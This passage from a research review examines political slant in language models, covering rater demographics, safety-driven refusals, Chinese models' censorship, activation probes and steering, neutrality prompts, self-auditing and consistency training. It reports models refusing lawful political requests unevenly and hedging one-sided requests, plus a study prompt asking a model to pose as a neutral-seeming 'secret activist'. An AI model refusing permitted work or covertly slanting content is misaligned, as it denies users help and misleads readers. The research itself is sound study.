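Santurkar and colleagues point out that this shift matches the demographics of the raters OpenAI described in its paper on InstructGPT, an early tuned model. Most of those raters were young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, and the tuned models matched older people poorly, but so did the base models, which hadn't been trained on ratings. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the base models. The survey covered only people in the United States, so it can't show whether a model resembles raters elsewhere. The match suggests that the raters may have caused the shift, but the tuning also involved example answers and guidelines, which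 could have had the same effect.

Reward models, which learn most directly from raters' choices, gave a different result. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 of the Pew questions. The models ranked the 60 groups in a similar order and best matched people from the American South with less formal education. If reward models simply reproduced their raters' politics, they should have matched the same liberal graduates as OpenAI's tuned models.

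The method could explain part of this. Elle converted the reward scores into probabilities, and scores that are close together produce a nearly even spread over the options. That spread best matches the most divided group, whatever its politics. Fulay and colleagues also found that reward models preferred left-leaning statements in their tests, which is another reason not to read Elle's result as a conservative lean.

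### Who the raters are

OpenAI described the InstructGPT raters in 2022. A year later, Santurkar and colleagues noted that the data and the raters behind OpenAI's production systems were not public. The 2022 description is therefore a poor guide to who rates the answers of current models.

Academic studies describe their raters in more detail, and they show how hard it is to recruit a balanced pool. Ali and colleagues aimed for an even political spread on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, but 54% of their participants were liberal or rather liberal and 19% were conservative or rather conservative. Only 4% were over 60. Pofcher and colleagues used the same website and got equal thirds by assigning each batch of comments to one person from each of three political groups. A developer who recruits online without such quotas could easily get a pool that leans left.

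A developer can also replace the raters with a judge model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model compares answers using a written list of principles. Ali and colleagues object that this settles questions of value in advance for people who would disagree. Using a judge model also replaces the raters' political leanings with those of the judge and whoever wrote the principles.

Pofcher and colleagues' results add to the evidence that judge models lean politically. Besides GPT-4o mini, they tested Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without training on the comments. All three matched the Democrats' labels more often than the Republicans', by three to four percentage points. These models are small and dated. A gap of that size could be harmless in a pool of varied raters, but a single judge applies the same lean to every comparison, with no second rater whose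 disagreement might expose it.

Recruiting more raters from a neglected group doesn't change a judge model that isn't trained on their ratings. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared how four small models and people from various regions rated offensive content. In most of their comparisons, the models' ratings were least similar to those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa, although these men were the largest group of raters. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more raters from a group is not enough to bring a model closer to it. Their experiment can't show this, because they didn't train the models on anybody's ratings.

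### From ratings to summaries

A modest imbalance among raters could matter in a neutral task if their politics affect which summary they prefer. For example, if liberals in a pool with the same political mix as Ali and colleagues' preferred the summary that ends with the hospitals 60% of the time, conservatives 40% and centrists 50%, the whole pool would prefer it 53.5% of the time. If the model initially wrote both endings equally often, training it to completion with DPO would raise the share of summaries that end with the hospitals to about 80% with beta at 0.1, and to 53.5% with beta at 1.

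The assumed 60/40 difference is the weak point of this example. Partisans on both sides may make nearly the same choices between two competent summaries, especially if the guidelines require them to check each one against the source. In Stray and colleagues' study, the two sides approved of balanced answers almost equally. Raters may also care more about length or clarity than about which argument comes last.

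Researchers could settle the question by applying Ali and colleagues' design to news summaries. Liberals and conservatives would rate the same pairs of summaries, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each group's ratings. They would then compare how the two copies drift on a balanced set of new articles.

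## Does safety fine-tuning add a slant, remove one or hide it?

Safety fine-tuning can slant a model by making it refuse or qualify one side's requests more often than the other's. Post-training as a whole makes answers to political prompts more balanced, but the model can still write partisan text. No study appears to have changed the safety data alone and then measured political stance, so nobody knows how much that data contributes to either effect. Nearly all the evidence concerns answers to requests rather than summaries or edits.

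### How refusals and caveats can favour one side

Safety training teaches a model when to refuse, and it can set that threshold differently for two groups. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested this with requests for jokes, swapping the speaker and the target. The five models refused more often when a man wanted a joke about women than when a woman wanted one about men. They also refused requests from thin people for jokes about fat people more often than the reverse. A developer may intend this, believing that ridicule harms some groups more than others. But people disagree about that belief along political lines, so a model that applies it is not politically neutral.

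A high refusal rate doesn't by itself make a model uneven. In the country-swapping test from *Poli-Bias*, GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of prompts outright and Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6%. But when GPT-OSS refused one version of a prompt, it usually refused the other too. It refused exactly one version in 3.8% of pairs, and Qwen did so in 12.2%. That works out to about 9% of GPT-OSS's refusals and 58% of Qwen's.

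Refusals can also hide a slant from researchers who score them as neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses 80% of users and tells the rest what they want to hear. If every refusal is scored at the midpoint of the scale, this model looks almost the same as one that ignores users' politics.

Caveats can favour one side even when the model never refuses. Suppose one user asks for a speech supporting a visa bill and another asks for one opposing it. The model writes both, but warns only the first user that the speech leaves out important evidence. A summary could favour one side in the same way by adding "critics dispute this" only to the supporters' claims. In Phan and colleagues' tests, five leading models volunteered counterarguments or hedges in 27% to 42% of their answers to one-sided requests. Those rates don't show whether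 the models added them equally often for both sides.

A developer's policy can also class a whole topic as harmful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked the Chinese model Kimi for help organising a lawful petition. Kimi gave a practical plan for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

There is a little evidence that safety fine-tuning affects neutral tasks. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that the share of sanitised court summaries fell from 12.3% to 3.7% after researchers suppressed a model's tendency to refuse. This result concerns omitted details rather than political stance.

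### What Chinese models withhold

Chinese models show how the direction of a slant can depend on who defines harm. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that endangers national unity or social stability. Services must register with the regulator before public launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

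Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain it. Models also sometimes withheld information when they did answer. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully.

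Pan and Xu compared finished models, so differences in data or engineering could contribute to the gap. Liu and colleagues controlled for more of these differences by changing only the place names and the word for the government in each request. Their 216 requests all concerned lawful, non-violent politics. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused them in English.

| Developer's country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
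|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The American models also refused more often when the request was set in China, possibly because organising a petition there could put the user at risk. Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain their refusals. If so, the same risk may explain part of the Chinese models' gap, but that gap is 62 percentage points, compared with 23 for the American models.

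The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 41.7% of requests to express opposition to it, so their refusals do more than protect the government from criticism. Liu and colleagues connect this with earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. Neither a left–right scale nor a scale from pro-government to anti-government would capture this pattern.

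Other governments' priorities may produce different patterns. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals were only statements that the model didn't recognise the person.

Counting refusals misses some answers that withhold information without openly refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, followed one model family across three generations. Refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party fell from 25% to zero, while answers moved closer to the official narrative. The fall in refusals is more reliable than the shift in narrative,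 because a single judge model scored the narratives, and Frank found that judge models flagged political evasion two to three times as often as people did.

### Partisan structure behind balanced answers

If post-training only hides a slant, the finished model should still contain it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisan structure in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the chat model's internal activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 of 32 would rank the Republican one as more Republican about 93.5% of the time.

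The probe defines a direction in activation space. A text's position along this direction is its partisan score, which is positive on the Republican side and negative on the Democratic side. Tam calculated the score for 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", in both versions of the model.

| Version | Lowest score | Highest score | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
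| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 | 0.235 |
| Chat | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.070 |

The text changed too. The base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The chat model described the policies and listed arguments on both sides.

The base model's highest score came from one sentence, about the conservative Heritage Foundation. Without it, the standard deviation of the base model's scores would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the chat model's. But the scores are a poor measure of stance. The chat model's answers were balanced, yet they averaged 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080. Tam attributes most of this to a constant carried over from the tweets, and some of it to a formal style with numbered points that happened to be more common in Republican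 tweets.

The prompt format could also have narrowed the range. If Tam used the usual chat format and took the score at the last token, every prompt to the chat model ended with the same marker. The base model's prompts ended with different words.

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler patterns called features. Five of them matched political content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. On these 84 prompts, the five features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the chat model. Adding the anti-Biden feature to the base model's activations made that model call federal diversity programmes "a joke". With the same change, the chat model still described what the programmes were for.

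Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but disconnects it from the output. The evidence that the structure is left over from the base model is indirect, because both the probe and the features come from the chat model. A probe trained on the base model would be a better test.

The claim about a severed connection conflicts with Tam's companion study. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) amplified the whole partisan direction in the chat model while it completed 150 political prompts. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when amplified to the right, and praised the policy as a fairer way to provide healthcare when amplified to the left. Some completions also attributed invented quotations to real politicians.

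The effect also appeared in answers to some prompts with no obvious politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if Tam had amplified the direction to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines if Tam had amplified it to the right. Its answers about home energy barely changed.

So the direction can still affect the output if the intervention is strong enough. In *The Neutral Mask*, adding a single feature moved the partisan score at most an eighth as far as adding the whole direction at the same strength. The two studies may also have used different prompt formats. In the companion study, even when Tam removed the partisan direction, the chat model continued the Medicare sentence like an opinion column, calling the policy a step back for patient care. In *The Neutral Mask*, it answered the same prompt like a chatbot,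 with a neutral description. If the prompt format caused this difference, some of the chat model's neutrality depends on being addressed as a chatbot.

Amplification is also imprecise. Tam gives examples but doesn't count how often the stance moved in the intended direction. In one example, amplifying to the right produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. Removing the direction also led to an invented newspaper byline, so the false attributions may come from disturbing the model's activations rather than from partisanship.

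### Would hidden structure affect ordinary use?

A model can encode how partisans write without slanting its output. It needs this information to recognise a partisan article and summarise the argument faithfully, so removing it entirely could make summaries worse. The information becomes a problem if it affects neutral tasks or if something in an ordinary conversation triggers its use.

Political cues from people who ask for a summary might affect a model much as editing its activations does. Tam suggests that such cues could build up over a conversation, but didn't test this. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a stated party identity changes a model's questionnaire answers, but didn't show that Tam's direction is the cause. Researchers could test whether this direction matters for summaries by checking if a model's partisan score while reading an article predicts how far the summary drifts.

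*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that post-training can hide what a model would otherwise answer. The researchers gave 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused to answer, they looked at the probabilities it gave to the permitted options. On sensitive questions, these probabilities matched the local survey slightly better (0.718, where 1 is a perfect match) than the answers the models gave freely (0.690). The gap is small, and the models may have refused questions that were easier to predict.

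Olmo 3 32B refused 9% of the sensitive questions after SFT, 19% after preference tuning and 36% after reinforcement learning, while the accuracy of its other answers didn't fall. This fits the idea that later training hides answers without erasing what the model has learned. But the questions were about national values rather than party positions, and no training stage used only safety data.

Post-training may change more than a model's default stance. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more averse to harm than people in surveys, and traced the difference to post-training. Even when told to play a malicious character, the models didn't become less averse to harm than people are. This doesn't prove that they have lost the ability to show less aversion, since changing their activations might still restore it, but post-training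 has at least put that ability out of reach of ordinary users.

### Stereotypes that depend on the task

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that avoids stereotypes in one task also avoids them in another. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on subjects such as gender, race and caste. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model makes the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 means no overall preference. The study did not measure support for political parties.

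When asked whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee, a model declined to choose. Brahmins are at the top of the Hindu caste hierarchy and Chamars are near the bottom. When asked to fill in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred", the same model chose the Brahmin. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that safety training has redirected. But the sentence is about how people were regarded, so the answer could reflect knowledge of the prejudice rather than endorsement of it.

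They mainly contrast a score of 0.16 when a model judges which of two sentences is more plausible with 0.87 when it completes sentences. The lower score matches the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which avoided stereotypes on the task that looked most like a bias test. However, the plausibility task always put the sentence about the disadvantaged group first, so a preference for one position could have produced part of the low score. The completion task asked for positive or negative text about a group, so the model was partly following instructions.

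GPT-5.4 mini showed the opposite pattern. When it was asked to choose between groups for a position, it refused 22.9% of the prompts but made the stereotypical choice in all the others. Its score on sentence completion was only 0.574. The results support testing a model on several tasks, but they don't show that a model always appears least biased on obvious bias tests.

Kumar and colleagues also found that models refused 13.5% of requests to link a negative description to a political party, ideology or figure, but only 3.5% of requests with a positive one. Training a model to avoid insults would produce this gap even if the model treated all parties alike. The model would be slanted only if it protected one party from criticism more than another, which these averages can't show.

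### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a left lean is a predictable result of successful training. Developers want models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and Hagendorff argues that harmlessness and honesty favour the left. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but other research is relevant to each step of the argument.

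The argument starts from the claim that aligned models lean left. Hagendorff concedes that many of the studies behind this claim use poor methods, but finds their agreement convincing. Agreement is weaker evidence when studies use the same kind of questionnaire, because they share its flaws. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the measured lean depends on the test used. On Swiss referendum questions, for instance, Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. The claim that aligned models lean left is fairly safe for the opinions they state, but most of the open models tested leaned right when summarizing mixed news sources.

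Hagendorff attributes the lean to post-training, citing Rozado (2024) among other sources. *The political preferences of LLMs* reports a left lean in most of 24 chat models but not in five base models. Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive because those models struggled to answer coherently. If the left skew of pretraining data also contributes to the lean, harmlessness training is not the only cause.

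Hagendorff's argument depends on harmlessness being a left-leaning value. According to Hagendorff, developers' guidelines emphasise avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which liberals prioritise, and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Post-training does seem to make models more averse to harm, but that doesn't settle most political disputes, because the political direction comes from deciding whose harm counts, and how much. Opponents of abortion want to prevent harm to the foetus, and supporters want to prevent harm to the woman. Both sides of the visa debate could also appeal to harm, one to builders whose wages have stagnated and the other to patients in hospitals without enough nurses.

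Hagendorff also cites research, much of it correlational, linking left-led governments to better public health, less inequality and less militarisation. Even if left-wing policies prevent more harm, it doesn't follow that a model should favour them when someone asks for a neutral explanation. Recommending a tax policy is a very different application of harmlessness from refusing to help build a weapon.

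On honesty, Hagendorff argues that false claims about topics like climate change and vaccines are more common on the far right, so a truthful model will contradict the right more often. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it applies only to questions of fact. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness also leaned left on questions of value.

Hagendorff concludes from these premises that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that efforts to remove the lean work against alignment. But the size of the lean seems to depend on developers' choices. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found significant differences over progressive values even among American models (*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, 2026). Phan and colleagues also trained a model that passed 98% of paired requests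 testing even-handedness, up from 82%, without refusing any. Their result shows that one important kind of unevenness is avoidable, although a model that helps both sides equally may still have a lean.

The argument applies least to neutral tasks. A faithful summary of a conservative article doesn't commit the model to the author's opinions, and weakening the author's argument misinforms the reader. Honesty is therefore a reason to prevent drift to the left in such a summary. The model can still correct a false claim in the article, as long as it does the same for articles from both sides.

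### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of safety data, researchers would need two models that differ only in that data. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic did roughly this, training some models with ratings of helpfulness alone and others with ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, to compare how helpful and harmless they were. No study appears to have used this design to measure political stance, in either stated opinions or neutral tasks.

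None of the available comparisons isolates the effect of safety fine-tuning on slant. Tam's two versions of Llama differ in all of their post-training. Zahraei and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through training stages that mix safety data with other examples. Pan and Xu tested Llama 2 and a version called Llama2-uncensored, but measured refusals, response length and accuracy rather than slant. Both models refused so rarely that removing safety behaviour could hardly have reduced their refusal rates.

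Olmo 3's public data would make the experiment possible. Researchers could train two versions from the same base model, one on the original data and one with the safety examples in both SFT and preference tuning replaced by the same number of ordinary ones. Each version would summarise equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles and answer paired requests. This would also test Kennedy and colleagues' suggestion that cautious safety training pulls summaries to the centre. If it does, the version without safety examples should stay closer to the stance of its sources.

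## How much can instructions and other measures at run time correct?

Run-time measures change a model's input or how its output is handled, without changing the trained model. They can make answers to political questions more balanced and undo a slant that the user requested in the prompt. It is much less clear that they can remove a slant the model learned in training, and some make the model less helpful. Two of the trials below used summaries, but neither measured directional drift.

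### Telling the model to be even-handed

The easiest measure is a system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic adds a published prompt on even-handedness on claude.ai, but third-party programs that use the model through Anthropic's API (its interface for developers) don't get it automatically. To test the prompt's effect, Phan and colleagues ran their benchmark of paired requests on Claude Opus 4.7 with and without it.

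| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

Balance rose by 11.5 points and helpfulness fell by 11.9. The judge grades helpfulness on three levels, so the loss is equivalent to about one answer in four dropping a level, mostly from fully to partially helpful.

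Hedging equally on both sides could explain both changes. Training can produce the same combination, as in Claude 3 Opus, a much older model that scored 48.6% on sentiment consistency and only 24.4% on helpfulness.

Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting can't replace training, because the average of the balance and helpfulness scores barely changed. That average gives both scores equal weight, though. A public broadcaster might happily give up a point of helpfulness for a point of balance, but a student preparing for a debate would not.

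### Why users liked the neutral answers

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, who had Americans rate the slant of chatbots' answers, also tried a neutrality prompt, with a more encouraging result. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the prompt significantly reduced the left slant that users perceived, particularly among Republicans. Harrison reports that users also thought the neutral answers were of higher quality and trusted them more. When asked about the death penalty, for instance, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided.

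The two results are compatible because the requests were different. A two-sided reply is a good answer to a question like the one about the death penalty. Phan and colleagues asked for one-sided text, such as an argument that gun control is good, so a two-sided reply is only half of what the user wanted. The same hedging is therefore scored well in one test and poorly in the other. The studies also used different prompts and graders.

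Neither result shows that the model treated the two sides more fairly in substance. The neutral answers used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", and a reader may find such an answer neutral even if it gives one side the better arguments. In Phan and colleagues' test, more equal hedging could account for much of the gain.

A prompt can also make a model too neutral. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by Hall, describes a case from February 2024 in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but a general instruction to be neutral doesn't specify which questions are open.

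### Prompts for fairer summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found that most open models lean right when they merge balanced news articles into a summary. They tested four prompts meant to make these summaries fairer, and report the effects on fairness for mid-sized models, which had done best overall with a plain prompt.

| Prompt | What it tells the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives | Political mix generally closer to the sources |
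| Persona | Be an "unbiased summarisation assistant" | Political mix generally closer to the sources |
| Structured | Follow a list of rules, such as representing several sides and adding no opinions | Steadiest results across the measures, but the smallest gain in neutral tone |
| Reference | Use each publisher's known leaning and represent every article in proportion | Largest gain in neutral tone and largest loss of quality |

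The prompts easily changed the summaries' tone. They had mixed effects on the gap between the most and least represented leanings, and they slightly reduced the share of the articles' people and organisations that the summaries mentioned. They hardly affected how well a summary preserved the articles' sentiment towards the main people and organisations.

A neutral tone does not ensure fair representation. With the plain prompt, the three models that wrote the most neutral sentences (Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B) were also the three whose output differed most from their sources in political mix. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model tested, ranked first on neutral tone but last on matching the sources, so using a larger model doesn't solve the problem either. None of the study's five fairness measures records which way a model leans, so they can't show whether any prompt reduced the lean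 to the right.

Huang and colleagues measured quality partly with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words a summary shares with the articles. The reference prompt lowered the score from 0.323 to 0.276 for the smallest Gemma model and from 0.356 to 0.333 for the next smallest. The other prompts lowered these two models' scores by at most 0.019. The figures for the other families look unreliable, because under the reference prompt the score fell by exactly 0.038 for nearly every Llama and Qwen model, regardless of model size or article order. Separate measurements are unlikely to match to three decimal places.

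Word overlap is also a doubtful measure of a summary's usefulness. If an article calls a visa bill a "crackdown" and the summary says "tighter rules", the score falls, although a reader may prefer the summary's wording.

The researchers also had the largest model in each family compare the summaries from every model in the family, two at a time, and pick the fairest. This took four or five summaries and six to ten comparisons for each news event, but achieved little. Llama 3's summaries improved on one measure, Qwen2.5's barely changed, and Gemma 3's got worse on most measures.

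Huang and colleagues suspect that the Gemma judge was too small to follow its instructions. That doesn't explain why Qwen's judge, with 72 billion parameters, made so little difference. A judge may instead share the slant of the summaries it compares. Gemma 3 27B, the judge for its family, had written the most right-leaning summaries of all 13 models.

### Can a model correct itself?

Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had models revise their own summaries. Five open models with up to 14 billion parameters summarised the transcripts of 100 videos from the US Congress in about 100 words each. The procedure has three steps:

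1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model acts as an "internal auditor" and lists loaded language, partisan framing and deference to the user's ideology.
3. The model rewrites the draft, using the audit and the original transcript.

The drafts were slanted on purpose, using a prompt that told the model to call one side's arguments corrupt and dangerous, then write a summary heavily biased in favour of the other. Qwen3 32B graded neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5 (no bias).

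| Model | Ordinary neutral prompt | Slanted draft | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.66 | 2.65 | 4.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.60 | 1.14 | 4.34 |
| Phi-4 mini | 3.64 | 3.95 | 4.57 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.85 | 1.00 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.47 | 3.59 | 4.44 |
| Average | 4.24 | 2.47 | 4.49 |

The abstract overstates the improvement, giving it as 2.14 to 4.56. The 4.56 comes from a version with an extra reasoning prompt, whose drafts averaged 3.47, and the 2.14 doesn't match any average in the results. The improvement is still large for four of the five models. The exception is Phi-4 mini, whose slanted drafts scored higher than its ordinary summaries. Either it mostly didn't follow the instruction to be biased or the scores are noisy.

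The procedure requires the model to write three texts instead of one. The corrected summaries were about as good as ordinary ones on factual accuracy, coverage and coherence. A single-pass method did nearly as well against a milder slanted prompt. Before summarising, the model had to name the policy, list the arguments for and against it, plan a neutral opening and state that it would summarise both sides. This raised the average neutrality score from 1.72 to 4.16.

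These results show that a model can recognise and remove crude propaganda it has just written on request. Removing its own habitual slant is harder, because the model has the same slant when it audits a text as when it writes one. Suppose the auditor and the judge both regard a text at −0.15, slightly to the left, as neutral. The auditor will rewrite a right-wing draft at +0.8 until it reaches −0.15, and the judge will give the result full marks. A draft that starts at −0.15 will pass both checks unchanged.

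A judge from a different developer helps only if it has a different slant. Panchagnula and colleagues used no human raters and only one judge, which came from the same developer as one of the five models. Hall's essay raises the same objection to companies that grade their own chatbots, and reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from Americans' ratings.

An audit would depend less on the auditor's idea of the political centre if it compared the summary with its source. For example, a model could detect that a summary left out the article's mention of rising rents without having to judge what is neutral. The single-pass prompt partly does this by having the model list the arguments before it writes, but Panchagnula and colleagues tested that prompt only against deliberate slant. They didn't test auditing on ordinary summaries, though it might improve those too, since Phi-4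 mini and Ministral scored higher after self-correction than with an ordinary neutral prompt.

### Adjusting the scores behind a label

A model's output can also be changed without any instructions. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, did this for models that label tweets as left, centre or right. Before choosing a label, the model gives each option a raw score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers left the model frozen and trained a small add-on that reads its internal activations and calculates two numbers for each tweet: s, the correction between left and right, and g, the correction towards the centre. The new logits are

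left − s − g/2,

centre + μg,

right + μs − g/2,

where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that the add-on also learns.

For example, logits of 2 for left, 1 for centre and 0.5 for right give probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. If s is 2, g is 0 and μ is 0.5, the logits become 0, 1 and 1.5. The probabilities become 12%, 33% and 55%, so the label changes from "left" to "right".

Without the add-on, Qwen2.5 7B labelled almost every tweet as left-leaning. Training the add-on with 20% of the labelled tweets for each of 12 political topics raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.9% to 65.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 47.0% to 66.8%. Giving the models a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy only to 48.9% for Qwen and 54.4% for Llama.

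Accuracy here means agreement with the people who labelled the tweets. With the add-on, for instance, a model changed its label from left to right for a tweet calling stronger border control "the only way to restore order". Most readers would call that a correction, but the method would fit a partisan group's labels just as easily. Xia, Tang and Li present it as a way to match a model to particular annotators, which is a different aim from neutrality.

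The add-on should barely reduce general ability, because it changes only three label scores. For the same reason, it can't correct a summary. A model writing a summary chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and few of those words are politically left or right on their own. The method could help indirectly, by making a judge model's labels agree better with those of a politically mixed panel. Changing a model's activations while it writes, as Tam did, can affect whole texts, but it is imprecise.

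### Where a fixed correction fails

*Clash of Languages* (2026) suggests that measuring a model's average lean and instructing it to compensate would work badly. The paper examined how the position that models treat as neutral varies with the language of the prompt. The effect of language depended mostly on the topic, so no single offset could correct for a language. An even larger part of the variation, 88%, occurred between prompts that shared the same model, language and topic. A correction that suits one wording of a question about immigration could therefore overshoot on another.

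Other instructions can also override a neutrality prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested models' stated opinions under system prompts with different political framings. The framing explained 88% to 96% of the variation in the models' scores, and the choice of model explained less than 3%. The framing's share is high partly because the researchers chose framings from across the political spectrum. The model's small share is more informative, because a model whose training had made it firmly neutral would have resisted the framings. A business that builds a product on another developer's model can therefore slant it about as easily as the developer can balance it.

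Run-time measures work best against slant that is visible in the request or the wording, such as an order to favour one party or a loaded adjective. They do less to correct which people and arguments a summary includes and how it portrays them. Even a narrow instruction can fail, as with the grammar edit that reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars. These measures affect only the products that apply them, so a newspaper that builds a summariser on the API has to supply and test its own.

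## Which changes to training reduce drift and keep the model helpful?

Reinforcement learning that rewards both balance and substance has the best results so far. It made a small model much more even-handed and more willing to help with political requests. Training on a few hundred carefully written answers can also make a model explain disputes neutrally. Most of this evidence concerns answers to political questions. Two studies trained models on a neutral task, summarising news, but neither measured directional drift.

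### Why one score is not enough

Phan and colleagues measure and reward both balance and helpfulness, because they expect training for only one to sacrifice the other. Suppose one user asks for a speech in favour of the visa bill and another asks for a speech against it. The paper argues that a model trained only for balance would send both users the same list of pros and cons instead of a speech, while one trained only for helpfulness would write both speeches but might back one with evidence and fill the other with loaded words.

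A neutrality score alone can be misleading. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Google researchers Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained a model that gave neutral answers to about 99% of their test questions. But three of their ten question templates were requests for arguments on one side only, such as "Can you give me some argument against [topic]?". An answer that covers only one perspective isn't neutral by their definition, so the model must have given both sides in response to nearly all of these questions. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge would mark those answers down.

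### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues applied their method, Political Consistency Training, to Qwen3 14B. This was already a finished chat model, so a developer could add the method after all other training.

1. They took about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model keep the 500 or so with a clear left–right divide in US or Western politics.
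2. They built 500 prompts that ask for one side, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety", and 500 that only say "Tell me about" a topic, such as Nancy Pelosi.
3. For each "Tell me about" prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, called anchors. Its instructions were to act as a secret activist who seems neutral and makes no false claims.
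4. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the answers that Qwen wrote during training, using a different set of criteria for each kind of prompt.
5. The researchers updated Qwen with GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

For one-sided requests, the judge scores only helpfulness. It deducts 2 points if the model refuses or presents both sides without being asked, and gives 1 point for a well-supported answer. It gives the top reward, 2 points, to answers that take the requested side, address strong counterarguments and keep a measured tone.

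For "Tell me about" prompts, the judge places the answer on a scale between the two anchors. An answer in the middle earns 4 points for balance, a somewhat slanted one earns 2, and one as slanted as an anchor earns 1. The judge also gives 3 points for evidence with a real conclusion, 1 for avoiding a conclusion, and 0 for saying almost nothing. The reward is the product of the two scores, and the table compares this with adding them.

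| Answer to "Tell me about the visa bill" | Balance | Substance | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with evidence and a conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Somewhat slanted, with evidence and a conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced, but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Balanced, but almost empty | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If Qwen wrote these four answers, the average reward with multiplication would be 5.5. Fence-sitting would fall below that, so training would discourage it. An empty answer would get nothing, however balanced it was. With addition, fence-sitting would tie with the somewhat slanted answer, and the empty answer would get more than half the top reward. Even with multiplication, though, fence-sitting gets a higher reward than a well-argued answer as slanted as an anchor, which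 gets only 3 points.

### Results on Qwen3 14B

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency (balance) | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
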